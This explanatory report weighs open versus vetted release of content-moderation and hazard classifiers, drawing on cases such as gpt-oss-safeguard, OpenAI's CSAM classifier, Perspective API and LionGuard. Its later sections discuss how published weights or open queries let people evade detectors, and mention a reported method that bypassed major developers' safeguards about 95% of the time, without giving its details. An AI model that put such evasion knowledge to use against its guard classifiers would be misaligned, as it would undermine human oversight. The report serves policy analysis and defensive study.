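# Whether classifiers for harmful and hazardous content should be released openly

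## What these classifiers do and what it means to release one

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label or score to a piece of content, such as the likelihood that a comment is hateful. The content can be a post, an image, a video or a request to a chatbot. Content-moderation classifiers flag content that a platform's rules or the law forbid, such as harassment and sexual imagery. Hazard classifiers flag content that could help someone cause serious physical harm, such as instructions for a weapon or the genetic sequence of a pathogen. Platforms and AI companies use classifiers to check far more material than human reviewers could. A developer who builds a good one must decide who else may use it.

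OpenAI has released some classifiers openly and restricted access to another. On 29 October 2025 it published the weights (the trained parameters) of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), classify text under any written policy the user supplies. The licence lets anyone download the models, change them and run them on their own machines. On 16 November 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI announced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which organisations must apply to use because OpenAI did not offer it for download. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the classifier is free, but applicants need a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children,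 the US clearinghouse for such reports. ROOST builds free safety software for online platforms and worked with OpenAI on both launches.

Publishing the weights is called open-weight release. The CSAM classifier is offered through vetted access, in which only approved applicants may use a model, usually through a service that the developer runs and can withdraw. Both decisions can be right only if the two tools differ in a way that affects what people could do with them.

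### How a score becomes a decision

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI built its text moderation classifier. The team first defined the categories. For example, they put hateful content that calls for violence in a severe subcategory and derogatory stereotypes in a milder one, and excluded hate speech quoted for commentary. Human annotators then labelled samples of text using these definitions. The team took a GPT language model already trained on a large body of text, replaced its last layer with eight small networks, one per category, and trained the model to reproduce the annotators' labels. Given a new text, the model returns a separate score from 0 to 1 for each category.

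A model of this kind is trained only on examples, not on the written definitions, and it can learn accidental patterns in those examples. Of 21 training samples that contained the words "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, and the model came to flag the phrase on its own.

Most kinds of harmful text are rare, which makes it hard to collect enough examples to train a classifier. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Annotators working through random traffic would spend nearly all their time on harmless text. The team therefore scored the traffic with the current version of the model and sent annotators a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the model's predictions were least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way belonged in at least one forbidden category,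 against 3.4% of texts chosen at random. When a company decides what to release, the labelled data can therefore be more valuable than the training method, because someone who knows the method still needs comparable data to reproduce the classifier.

An operator turns a classifier's scores into decisions by choosing a threshold, the score above which the system flags content. Three quantities measure how good these decisions are. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so an operator who wants to catch more harmful items must accept flagging more harmless ones.

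Precision depends on something outside the model, namely how common the harmful content is. Take 1,000,000 posts of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful, and a classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. It correctly flags 9,000 harmful posts. It also flags 2% of the 990,000 harmless ones, which makes 19,800 mistakes. Of 28,800 flags, about 31% are right. In general, if *p* is the harmful share, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With the same recall and false-positive rate throughout, the results look like this:

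| Harmful share of posts | Correct flags per million posts | False flags per million posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 0.04% | 360 | 19,992 | 1.8% |
| 0.017% | 153 | 19,997 | 0.8% |

The top row corresponds to a test set that is half harmful, and the last two rows use the rates that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm and hateful threats. The difference in rates is one reason precision can be very different on real traffic than on a test set, as ROOST warns about the CSAM classifier. At the lowest rate in the table, and with recall still at 90%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 6,500 harmless posts if half its flags were to be right.

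A classifier with low precision can still be useful. In biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out text that might matter, and a slower reasoning model then judges that text. A false flag at the early stage uses a little extra computing time. If the same flag removed a post or closed an account, it would harm a user, so the right threshold depends on what a flag leads to.

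### Four kinds of tool

Hash matching, the oldest tool for finding abuse imagery, computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, from an uploaded file and compares it with a list of fingerprints from material that people have already verified. It does not estimate whether a file is abusive. Google offers a version for video, CSAI Match, which finds known abusive segments. Hash matching cannot find a newly made image, because its fingerprint is not on any list. Google's *Using AI to help organizations detect and report child sexual abuse material* describes earlier efforts as relying on matching alone, and presents the company's image classifier as a way to find material that nobody had yet confirmed. Companies now tend to want both. OpenAI, for example, has also run a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on uploads to look for possibly new material.

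In this setting, "classifier" usually means a fixed-category classifier. The developer chooses the categories before training, as Markov and colleagues did. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma as "prebaked" for this reason. An operator can adjust the threshold, but changing what counts as harassment requires relabeling examples and retraining the model.

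A policy-following classifier removes that step. The user of gpt-oss-safeguard writes a policy, and the model applies it to the content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The guide recommends including four parts in the policy: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and a few examples close to the line. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) seem to work best. The output can be a bare 0 or 1, or it can name the rule with a short rationale. A gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, and a shop could use the same model to find reviews that look fake. Gpt-oss-safeguard is slower than a fixed-category classifier, and a dedicated classifier with enough good training data can still outperform it.

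Developers who openly release a fixed-category classifier know roughly what it will flag, at least until someone retrains it. With a policy-following classifier, whoever writes the policy decides what the model should flag.

A guard model is a classifier placed to screen the requests going into a generative model, the answers coming out, or both. OpenAI uses one for image generation. It checks the user's text and images and can block the request, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Llama Guard, a fixed-category classifier, was built for this purpose, but a policy-following classifier can also be used this way.

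### Five levels of exposure

Between keeping a classifier secret and publishing its weights there are several intermediate arrangements. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, distinguish five levels at which a developer can expose a detector to an adversary. They had detectors of AI-generated media in mind, and worried that wider access makes a detector easier to circumvent, but the levels carry over to other classifiers. From the least exposed to the most:

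- Private use. A single organisation controls the unpublished model, does not disclose that it exists and never lets outsiders infer its results. Nobody outside can name a current example, by definition. The nearest known case is Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI has described that one publicly.
- Controlled access. The developer hosts the model, decides who may query it and can limit how often. OpenAI's CSAM classifier belongs here, and so does the Content Safety API, through which Google offers its own tools to applicants it approves.
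- Published method without weights. The developer describes the model fully, but nobody can run it without training it on suitable data. Markov and colleagues come close: they published the architecture, the training procedure and a labelled dataset, and kept the production data and the weights. It is an impure case, because outside developers can also query the finished model.
- Open queries. Anyone can submit a nearly unlimited number of items and see the results. Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, is a rough fit, since it has set quotas and taken requests for access. It will go out of service after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.
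- Published weights. The public can run the model itself and inspect every parameter. This is the level of gpt-oss-safeguard.

A company can end up allowing open queries without releasing anything. If a social network automatically labels or removes whatever its classifier flags, every user can test the classifier by posting. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore count fast automatic action as open access, and note that delayed action gives an adversary a weaker signal. So it makes sense to compare a proposed release with the exposure the classifier already has in use, which may be considerable.

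The levels also differ in whether a developer can reverse a release. A developer that hosts the classifier can notice unusual traffic, lock an account or shut the service down. Once other people have a copy of the weights, the developer cannot do any of this or know who else has obtained them.

The ordering ranks classifiers by how much they help someone trying to evade them. It doesn't account for a government that wants to sort its citizens' messages, which needs a model it can run in bulk on its own material, preferably without a host watching. Published weights fully meet that need. Open queries would meet it only as long as the host tolerated the use, and controlled access might not meet it at all.

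### Dual use and two other harms

A tool is dual-use if the same function can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A classifier's function is to score content. A moderator can use the scores to find and remove threats, but someone else can use them for a purpose the developer would reject, even when the model works correctly. The main routes of misuse are evasion (changing harmful content until the classifier no longer flags it), using the classifier to produce or find the content it detects, and using it to censor or watch people.

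Classifiers also do harm when well-meaning people use them as intended, a problem distinct from dual use. Markov and colleagues report that an early version of OpenAI's text classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Missing harmful content can be worse than flagging harmless content. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal of the new CSAM classifier had a recall of about 61% on abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

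Operators' false confidence in a classifier is a separate problem. In a 2020 competition to build deepfake detectors, which Leibowicz and colleagues discuss, the entry that ranked first on videos made for the contest was about 83% accurate. On videos from real users, its accuracy fell to about 57%, not far above chance, and it ranked 905th. A newsroom that had chosen the detector by its contest score would have trusted it far too much. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes a similar problem with CSAM tools, where safety teams without performance data set thresholds wrongly and send human reviewers to the wrong places.

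A rough way to tell these harms apart is to imagine that the classifier made no mistakes. Honest errors would disappear and confidence in the tool would be justified, but the tool would be more useful to a censor. Evasion is harder to place because it depends on gaps that a perfect classifier wouldn't have. It still belongs under dual use, because the evader checks a score for the same reason as the moderator, to learn whether the content will be flagged.

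The remedies differ as well. An operator who trusts a weak tool too much needs to know how well it performs, and a developer can publish that information without releasing the model. OpenAI did this for its CSAM classifier by publishing a model card, which describes how the developer trained and tested the model and where it falls short. ROOST calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. The recall figures above come from it, and Rodriguez and colleagues could point out the disparity without access to the weights.

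## What open release offers: wider access and outside scrutiny

A developer can publish a classifier's error rates without releasing the model, as OpenAI did with its CSAM classifier, so the case for publishing weights has to rest on something that a model card can't supply. Supporters of open release point to two benefits. People who need a classifier but can't build one could run a copy of someone else's, and outsiders could examine a tool that affects what millions of people may post. ROOST makes both arguments in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, which it helped to launch. The two arguments rest on different evidence, so they need separate tests.

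### Who needs a classifier they cannot build

The argument for wider access has four premises: some people need to detect harmful or hazardous content but can't build a classifier themselves, an open model gives them one cheaply, they can use it while keeping private text on their own machines, and it works well enough to help.

Small platforms are the usual example. If self-harm were as common on a forum as the 0.04% that OpenAI found among its users' prompts, a forum with 10,000 posts a day would see about four such posts daily. At that rate, its moderators would need years to collect the thousands of examples needed to train a conventional classifier. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) write in *CoPE* that platforms earn very little per post and moderation brings in no revenue, so moderation teams rarely get priority for hardware. Communities that write their own rules, such as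 subreddits and Discord servers, have even less to spend. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, quotes Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks small enterprises couldn't train a model like gpt-oss-safeguard on their own.

Commercial classifiers serve some communities badly, so being able to pay for one isn't always enough. Many Singaporeans write in Singlish, an English creole that mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. One of its slurs for Indian nationals, "ceca", is the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, and a classifier without local knowledge would probably miss it. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) describe a classifier for Singlish that they built at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They collected forum comments, had three commercial language models label them, and trained the classifier on the comments where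 all three agreed.

Foo and Khoo then compared classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. LionGuard scored 0.819, OpenAI's moderation service 0.675, Perspective API 0.588 and Llama Guard 0.459. The comparison somewhat favours LionGuard, because the test labels came from the same three language models as the training labels. The team also had three people label each of about 12,000 comments, but all three agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" for only 52.9% of them, so human labels would not have been an easy fix.

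A company that offers a chatbot can put guard models around it, while someone who downloads an open-weight language model has to add their own. An open guard model helps a school or start-up that wants a filter, but it doesn't stop a user who wants harmful answers from leaving the filter out.

### Cost and privacy

An open classifier is free to download but not to run. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, the larger has 117 billion parameters and the smaller has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active at a time. Both reason in words before they answer, which takes time and computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. It limits this use with small first-stage classifiers, and sometimes runs the reasoning model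 in the background so that users don't have to wait but OpenAI can still intervene. A small platform that copied this arrangement would also need a first-stage classifier.

Zentropi's CoPE is cheaper to run. It has 9 billion parameters and returns a single 0 or 1 without reasoning first. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that it answers in under 200 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre chip, and that it can run on one "consumer-grade" card, though their example, Nvidia's L40S, is also a data-centre product. They set the limit for checking a post before it appears at 100 milliseconds, so their reported speed doesn't establish whether CoPE is fast enough.

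GovTech's second version of LionGuard needs far fewer resources to train. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an existing embedding model turns each text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small network turns those numbers into scores. Only the small network needs training. It takes up 3.2 megabytes, was trained on 26,207 texts, and can be retrained in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. The Singapore government uses LionGuard 2 on a platform that serves its own agencies.

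Running a model locally also avoids sending users' messages to another company. According to *Meet CoPE-B-S1*, Zentropi's October 2026 announcement of an open-weight successor to CoPE, safety teams often handle extremely sensitive data under strict compliance rules, and a cloud service isn't always the right place for it.

Open weights don't guarantee privacy. LionGuard 2's small network is public, but it relies on an OpenAI embedding model that runs on OpenAI's servers, so every message goes there first. Tan and colleagues also tested downloadable embedding models. On a Singlish benchmark, LionGuard 2 reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 88.1% with OpenAI's embeddings and 61.4% with the best open ones. GovTech also offers LionGuard 2 Lite, which uses a small, downloadable embedding model from Google, so users can keep their text on their own machines. Open release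 protects privacy only when every component runs locally, which in this case may reduce accuracy.

### Whether open classifiers work well enough

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on three tests. In the first, an internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under all of them. The other two tests use public data: the labelled dataset OpenAI released in 2022, and ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot.

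| Model | Public weights | Several policies at once, accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 dataset, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Yes | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | No | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | No | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

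The 46.3% is better than it looks, because a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Both open classifiers slightly outscored gpt-5-thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on this test. The result surprised OpenAI because the classifiers are much smaller.

The last two rows of the table matter as much as the first two for a decision about release. Gpt-oss, the general-purpose model from which OpenAI made the classifier, was already public, and anyone could have given it a moderation policy. The classifier scored 11 to 14 points higher than the gpt-oss model of the same size when applying several policies at once, but only about 2.5 to 4 points higher on the public datasets. These gains are the benefit of releasing the classifier, and they are much smaller than the benefit of having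 a classifier at all.

For complex risks, OpenAI still suggests a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples. It tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but used exam questions in a chat and no classification tasks, so the results provide little evidence of how the model would moderate a forum in Swahili.

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE to follow written policies using a method they call contradictory example training. They showed the model the same posts under conflicting policies, such as a broad hate speech policy that bans microaggressions and a narrow one that bans only violent threats against a few groups. The right answer changes with the policy, so a model can't do well on this data by learning what hate speech usually looks like.

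On the team's own hate speech test, CoPE reached an F1 of 91%, against 87% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On harassment, CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o 30%. On Ethos, a hate speech dataset from other researchers, CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 84%, with Llama Guard 3 at 83% and ShieldGemma at 82%. CoPE had led Llama Guard 3 by 17 points and ShieldGemma by 11 on the internal test, but led them by only 1 and 2 points on Ethos. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested only English and ran no systematic fairness audit.

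*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), an independent comparison, found higher miss rates for the older guard models. It tested ten open-weight models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Hu excluded one benchmark, on everyday moral judgements, from the comparison of guard models because it falls outside their purpose. On the other six, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, whereas on Ethos they had missed 21% and 18%.

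Much of that gap probably comes from the range of harms tested. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested the guard models only on harms in the models' own category lists, while Hu included whatever each benchmark counts as harmful. ShieldGemma's policy, for example, covers only four types of harm. A platform whose problems fall within a model's list may get results close to the better figure. Safety-Flag doesn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, CoPE or LionGuard, so it can't confirm their developers' results, but it is a reason to discount those results for any use the developers didn't test.

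The guard models did raise fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. The general-purpose models' rates ranged from 10% for OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of the harmful items, to 85% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose open-weight model, had the best overall score, slightly ahead of two of OpenAI's smaller paid models. Like gpt-oss, it is an alternative already available to platforms that want a free classifier.

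Whether any of this is "well enough" depends on what happens without a filter. Hu scores a moderator by adding up its false alarms and misses, counting each miss as *λ* false alarms. If *p* is the harmful share of posts, *r* is recall, and *f* is the false-positive rate, the weighted error per post is *f*(1 − *p*) + *λp*(1 − *r*). Without a filter it is *λp*, because every harmful post gets through and no harmless one gets flagged. A filter is therefore better than nothing when *f* is below *λpr*/(1 − *p*).

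Suppose that 1% of posts are harmful and that one miss is as bad as ten false alarms. With the 65.5% recall that Hu measured, Llama Guard 3 would be worth using only if it flagged fewer than about 6.6% of harmless posts. Llama-3.1-8B would do far more harm than good. This test is strict because Hu's harmless items include prompts that researchers wrote to provoke false alarms. If a flag only puts a post in a moderator's queue, a false alarm also does less harm and *λ* goes up.

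Users can also retrain a model they have downloaded, which they cannot do with a fixed moderation service. On GovTech's Singlish benchmark, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 55.2% as Meta released it. After Tan and colleagues retrained it on Singlish text in a pilot, it reached 89.8%, slightly above their own much smaller classifier. Local text was also far more useful than public English data when they trained LionGuard 2. Its average F1 was 80.3% with Singaporean comments alone, 45.3% with public English datasets alone, and 81.5% with both.

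A shortage of local data can also limit how well a classifier works. LionGuard 2 scored 66.6% on the Tamil part of the same benchmark, below Google's commercial filter and Llama Guard 4, and adding machine-translated Tamil to the training data made it worse. For communities with little labelled text of their own, the lack of data is a bigger problem than the lack of free weights.

### The Perspective API case

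One argument for open release is that outsiders should be able to examine a classifier that influences what people may say or what researchers conclude, and that they need the weights to do so properly. The best-documented case involves a classifier whose weights stayed private.

Google's Jigsaw unit launched Perspective API in 2017. It was free, answered in a tenth of a second, and eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times used it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 compared other systems with Perspective and 18 critiqued it. The other 140 used it as a measuring tool: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to test how toxic such models or their inputs were.

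Perspective returned a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. However, its annotators could apply the label if either condition held, so the model learned a broader definition than the published one. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit Jigsaw's documentation did not mention.

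Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model from time to time and didn't always tell its users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 99,000 sentence openings. Researchers have a language model continue these openings and then score the continuations. The dataset's creators had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them with Perspective in February 2023, around 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic openings, but its printed counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of about 46%.

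The change carried over into model rankings. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, used Perspective to rank 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs, the values for 13 models changed. This led to 24 changes of rank, because one model's move also shifts its neighbours. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd. Most effects were smaller. The share of toxic outputs changed by 0.018 on average, and the least toxic models hardly moved. But HELM was only about six months old, and its users had no sign that some of its scores came from a different version of Perspective.

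Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. Rescoring the same text from one method, published a few months earlier, lowered a measure of worst-case toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. A team that scored its new method in 2023 but copied an older method's result from an earlier paper could have reported the effect of Jigsaw's update as progress.

Researchers also found biases. Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. It over-flagged African American English, rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. Outsiders could measure these biases by submitting text and comparing scores, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that they couldn't explain them because Jigsaw hadn't documented who the annotators were or how they worked. A dialect might score high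 because of who labelled it, what instructions they had, or which texts they saw.

Some developers used Perspective twice, first to remove toxic text from a language model's training data and then to grade the finished model. If the classifier over-flags a dialect, the filter removes much of the text in that dialect, and the model handles the dialect worse. Grading the model with the same classifier can't reveal this loss, and the loss may improve the model's grade.

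Perspective API, Jigsaw's tool for scoring text, will close on 31 December 2026. According to the closure notice, AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and users will get no direct help with moving to a replacement. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat or check a Perspective score. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to keep some record of how the tool behaved. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines.

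### How much published weights would have solved

Published weights would have solved the problem of silent retraining, because a researcher could have kept one copy and used it throughout. Companies could also have solved it without releasing weights, by numbering their versions and telling users about changes, as Pozzobon and colleagues ask them to do.

Open release makes it easier to keep a tool available if its host shuts it down. ROOST describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", and people who have downloaded a copy can keep using it, which a host's promise cannot guarantee. The alternative is to hand the tool to someone else, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a testing platform, to the non-profit MLCommons, but that depends on the company's goodwill when it loses interest.

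Access to the model's weights would have helped least with bias, because finding the biases took only queries, and Jigsaw published some of them itself. With the weights, an auditor could test without quotas and look inside the model for the features that raise a score. The auditor still couldn't see who labelled the examples or what instructions the labellers were given, which are the causes of bias that Hartmann and colleagues want to trace.

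Hartmann and colleagues use the failures to derive ten requirements for a replacement, and releasing the weights helps meet some of them much more than others.

| Requirement | What it asks for | What published weights contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version of the model, data and metric behind every result | A fixed copy that anyone can rerun |
| Validity | A clear statement of what the tool measures and where that stops applying | Nothing directly |
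| Contextuality | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and the conversation | A starting point for someone willing to rebuild the model |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree | A chance to recalibrate, for anyone with labels from several people |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for each language | Unlimited testing by outsiders |
| Independence | Open-source code, with no tie to a vendor or to the systems under evaluation | Survival if the developer leaves |
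| Transparency | Open weights, training data and annotation rules | One of the three |
| Legitimacy | A definition made together with the communities it affects | Nothing directly |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits and published fixes | Easier audits, with no duty to fix anything |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions | A surviving copy that nobody has to maintain |

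Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier meets both the reproducibility and the validity requirement. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages and, according to its documentation, rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free but closed, and OpenAI can change the model without changing its name, the same arrangement that caused the trouble with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written definition along with the text, although their developers trained them on fixed categories. Hartmann and colleagues consider the use of written definitions progress, but note that users track changes to their prompts no better than companies tracked changes to their models.

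This position paper doesn't build or test a replacement. It also acknowledges that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be worse without anyone being able to show it.

Gpt-oss-safeguard does better on reproducibility. A researcher who saves the weights, the settings and the exact policy can run the same measurement again in ten years. The model is less useful for checking OpenAI's own moderation. OpenAI calls it an open-weight version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, its internal tool, although ROOST presents the release as access to a model that is "currently used in some of the most consequential products". On the test with several policies, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%, so they make different decisions, and an audit of the public model can't show what the internal one would have decided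 about a given post. The release also leaves out the training data.

ROOST also values the model's written reasoning because it can show an organisation why a post broke the rules. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy the model was given. A moderator can use the reasoning to spot an ambiguous rule, but it would be weak evidence in an appeal.

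### Old copies stay in use

Jigsaw also repaired its model through the same retraining that spoiled the benchmarks. When it corrected a bias, every user got the correction at once, without doing anything. A developer that publishes weights can only release a new version and hope that people switch.

GovTech has replaced its first LionGuard classifier, but the files are still available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (GovTech, *lionguard-v1*). In tests by Tan and colleagues, a later build of that first version had an F1 of 58.4% on Singlish, against 88.1% for LionGuard 2, so anyone still running the first version has a much weaker filter than they could get for free. The download page for GovTech's *LionGuard 2* recently showed 100 downloads for version 2 and 32 for the newer version 2.1. These numbers are too small to prove much about users' habits, but they suggest that publishing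 a better version doesn't automatically move people to it, and that open weights alone don't bring a classifier wide use.

Whether a released classifier should change over time depends on the user. A researcher who compares results across years needs the model to stay the same, while a moderator needs updates that cover new slang and fix known errors. Numbered releases can serve both if the moderator checks for updates, but a small platform without the staff to build a classifier may also have nobody to check.

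### Whose idea of safety

Open release could also make one company's judgement the standard for everyone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, raised this objection to gpt-oss-safeguard in remarks to VentureBeat that Nolan quotes. If the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, Thickstun said, "we risk institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety" and cutting short research into what different parts of society need.

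Perspective's history makes the worry plausible. It became the standard because it was free, easy to use and early, and researchers then used its toxicity score for things it didn't measure, such as hate speech and political incivility. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, the scores for tweets by members of Congress matched human judgements of incivility with an F1 of at most 0.33 at any threshold. But Perspective was closed, so keeping a classifier closed doesn't prevent this kind of dominance. A classifier that is free to download could spread its definition further than Perspective did, but people could also change that definition, which Perspective's users couldn't do.

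The usual reply is that users of a policy-following classifier write their own rules. ROOST makes this point about gpt-oss-safeguard, and Chakrabarti and colleagues hope that CoPE will let small communities enforce standards that differ from those of the large platforms. The reply works well against the worry about official categories. A support forum for cancer patients can allow frank talk about bodies that a general filter for sexual content might flag, and it needs nobody's permission. (A government can write its own rules just as easily.)

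The reply is weaker where a written policy is unclear, because the model then has to interpret it. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. If a policy bans "threats" without saying whether an obvious joke counts, a model trained this way may decide as those experts would have. Users can reduce the problem by adding definitions and examples. But according to OpenAI's guide, good results depend on well-crafted policies, and a volunteer moderator may prefer to copy someone else's sample policy. If most users copy the same one, they will again be applying a single standard.

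Models also don't follow rules perfectly. Zentropi reports that its newest classifier scored 0.766 on a benchmark of how well models follow the policy they are given, up from 0.634 for the previous one, and that most off-the-shelf models handle subtle rules poorly. The benchmark is Zentropi's own, and the company sells access to its models. Even the best result it reports leaves room for a model to apply patterns learned in training instead of the user's rule. CoPE's training may not help with the most disputed cases, because Chakrabarti and colleagues used only policies clear enough for independent readers to apply almost identically. The Singaporean labellers had detailed instructions and agreed on barely half of the comments they saw.

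A few companies' views can also enter through the training labels, where users are less likely to notice them. Language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google labelled the comments for both versions of LionGuard. For the second version, Tan and colleagues chose the three models that agreed best with six human annotators, which should keep the labels close to local opinion on clear cases. Chakrabarti and colleagues labelled CoPE's training data with a tool built on GPT-4. The posts they checked by hand were mostly those on which the tool gave different answers under two wordings of a policy, so a mistake that GPT-4 made under both wordings could have entered the training data unchecked.

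## Whether release helps people evade detection

Anyone who can download a classifier to audit it can also use it to learn what it will miss before they post anything. Leibowicz and colleagues use the term "detection dilemma" for this problem, in which a detector becomes easier to circumvent as it becomes more accessible.

Their paper rests on informed opinion and ran no experiment. They held three hour-long workshops with ten people from media organisations, technology companies, machine-learning research and human rights work, who then had three weeks to comment on the early ideas. The paper uses six invented characters, from a teenage bully with a phone app to the technical head of a state intelligence team, to illustrate what people could do at each level of exposure. It concerns deepfake detectors as they stood at the end of 2020. Its scenarios imply roughly the following:

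| Exposure | Low skill: uses finished tools | Middling skill: can test a detector and combine existing tools | High skill: can do original research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Nothing until someone else builds an easy tool | Can hide what the detector looks for | Can also make better fakes |
| Open queries | Little | Gets past the detector eventually | Gets past the detector eventually |
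| Published method without weights | Little | Little | Can train a similar detector and learn some of its gaps |
| Controlled access | Nothing | Nothing | Can misuse a stolen account until the host notices |
| Private use | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing directly |

Even a private detector does badly on kinds of fakes it wasn't trained to recognise, so keeping it private only protects its ability to catch the kinds it already recognises.

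Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that no approach is best, but advise developers to aim for "goldilocks exposure". Sharing too little causes researchers to lose interest and leaves most defenders without the latest tools, while sharing too much also helps casual evaders. The team suggests keeping the strongest detectors for a few trusted organisations, which would use them sparingly, and offering weaker versions with query limits through civil society groups that vet their users. Leibowicz and colleagues concede that newsrooms in poorer countries could have little access unless someone pays for the vetting.

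### The dispute over gpt-oss-safeguard

The same disagreement came up within days of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard, when Nolan asked several experts about it. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Montreal research institute Mila, said that publishing the models "can help attackers as well as defenders". He expected that ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards would become easier to develop.

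Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that there might be "short-term pain", but thought that sharing how defences work eventually makes them hard to circumvent. Mavroudis also guessed that OpenAI saw little risk to its own models, because it has other safeguards, including people who keep testing for weaknesses.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought determined people would evade detection with or without the release. Trager's group had recently found, by chance, a method that bypassed the safeguards of every major developer about 95% of the time. On this view, a public classifier is worth having because it stops less determined people.

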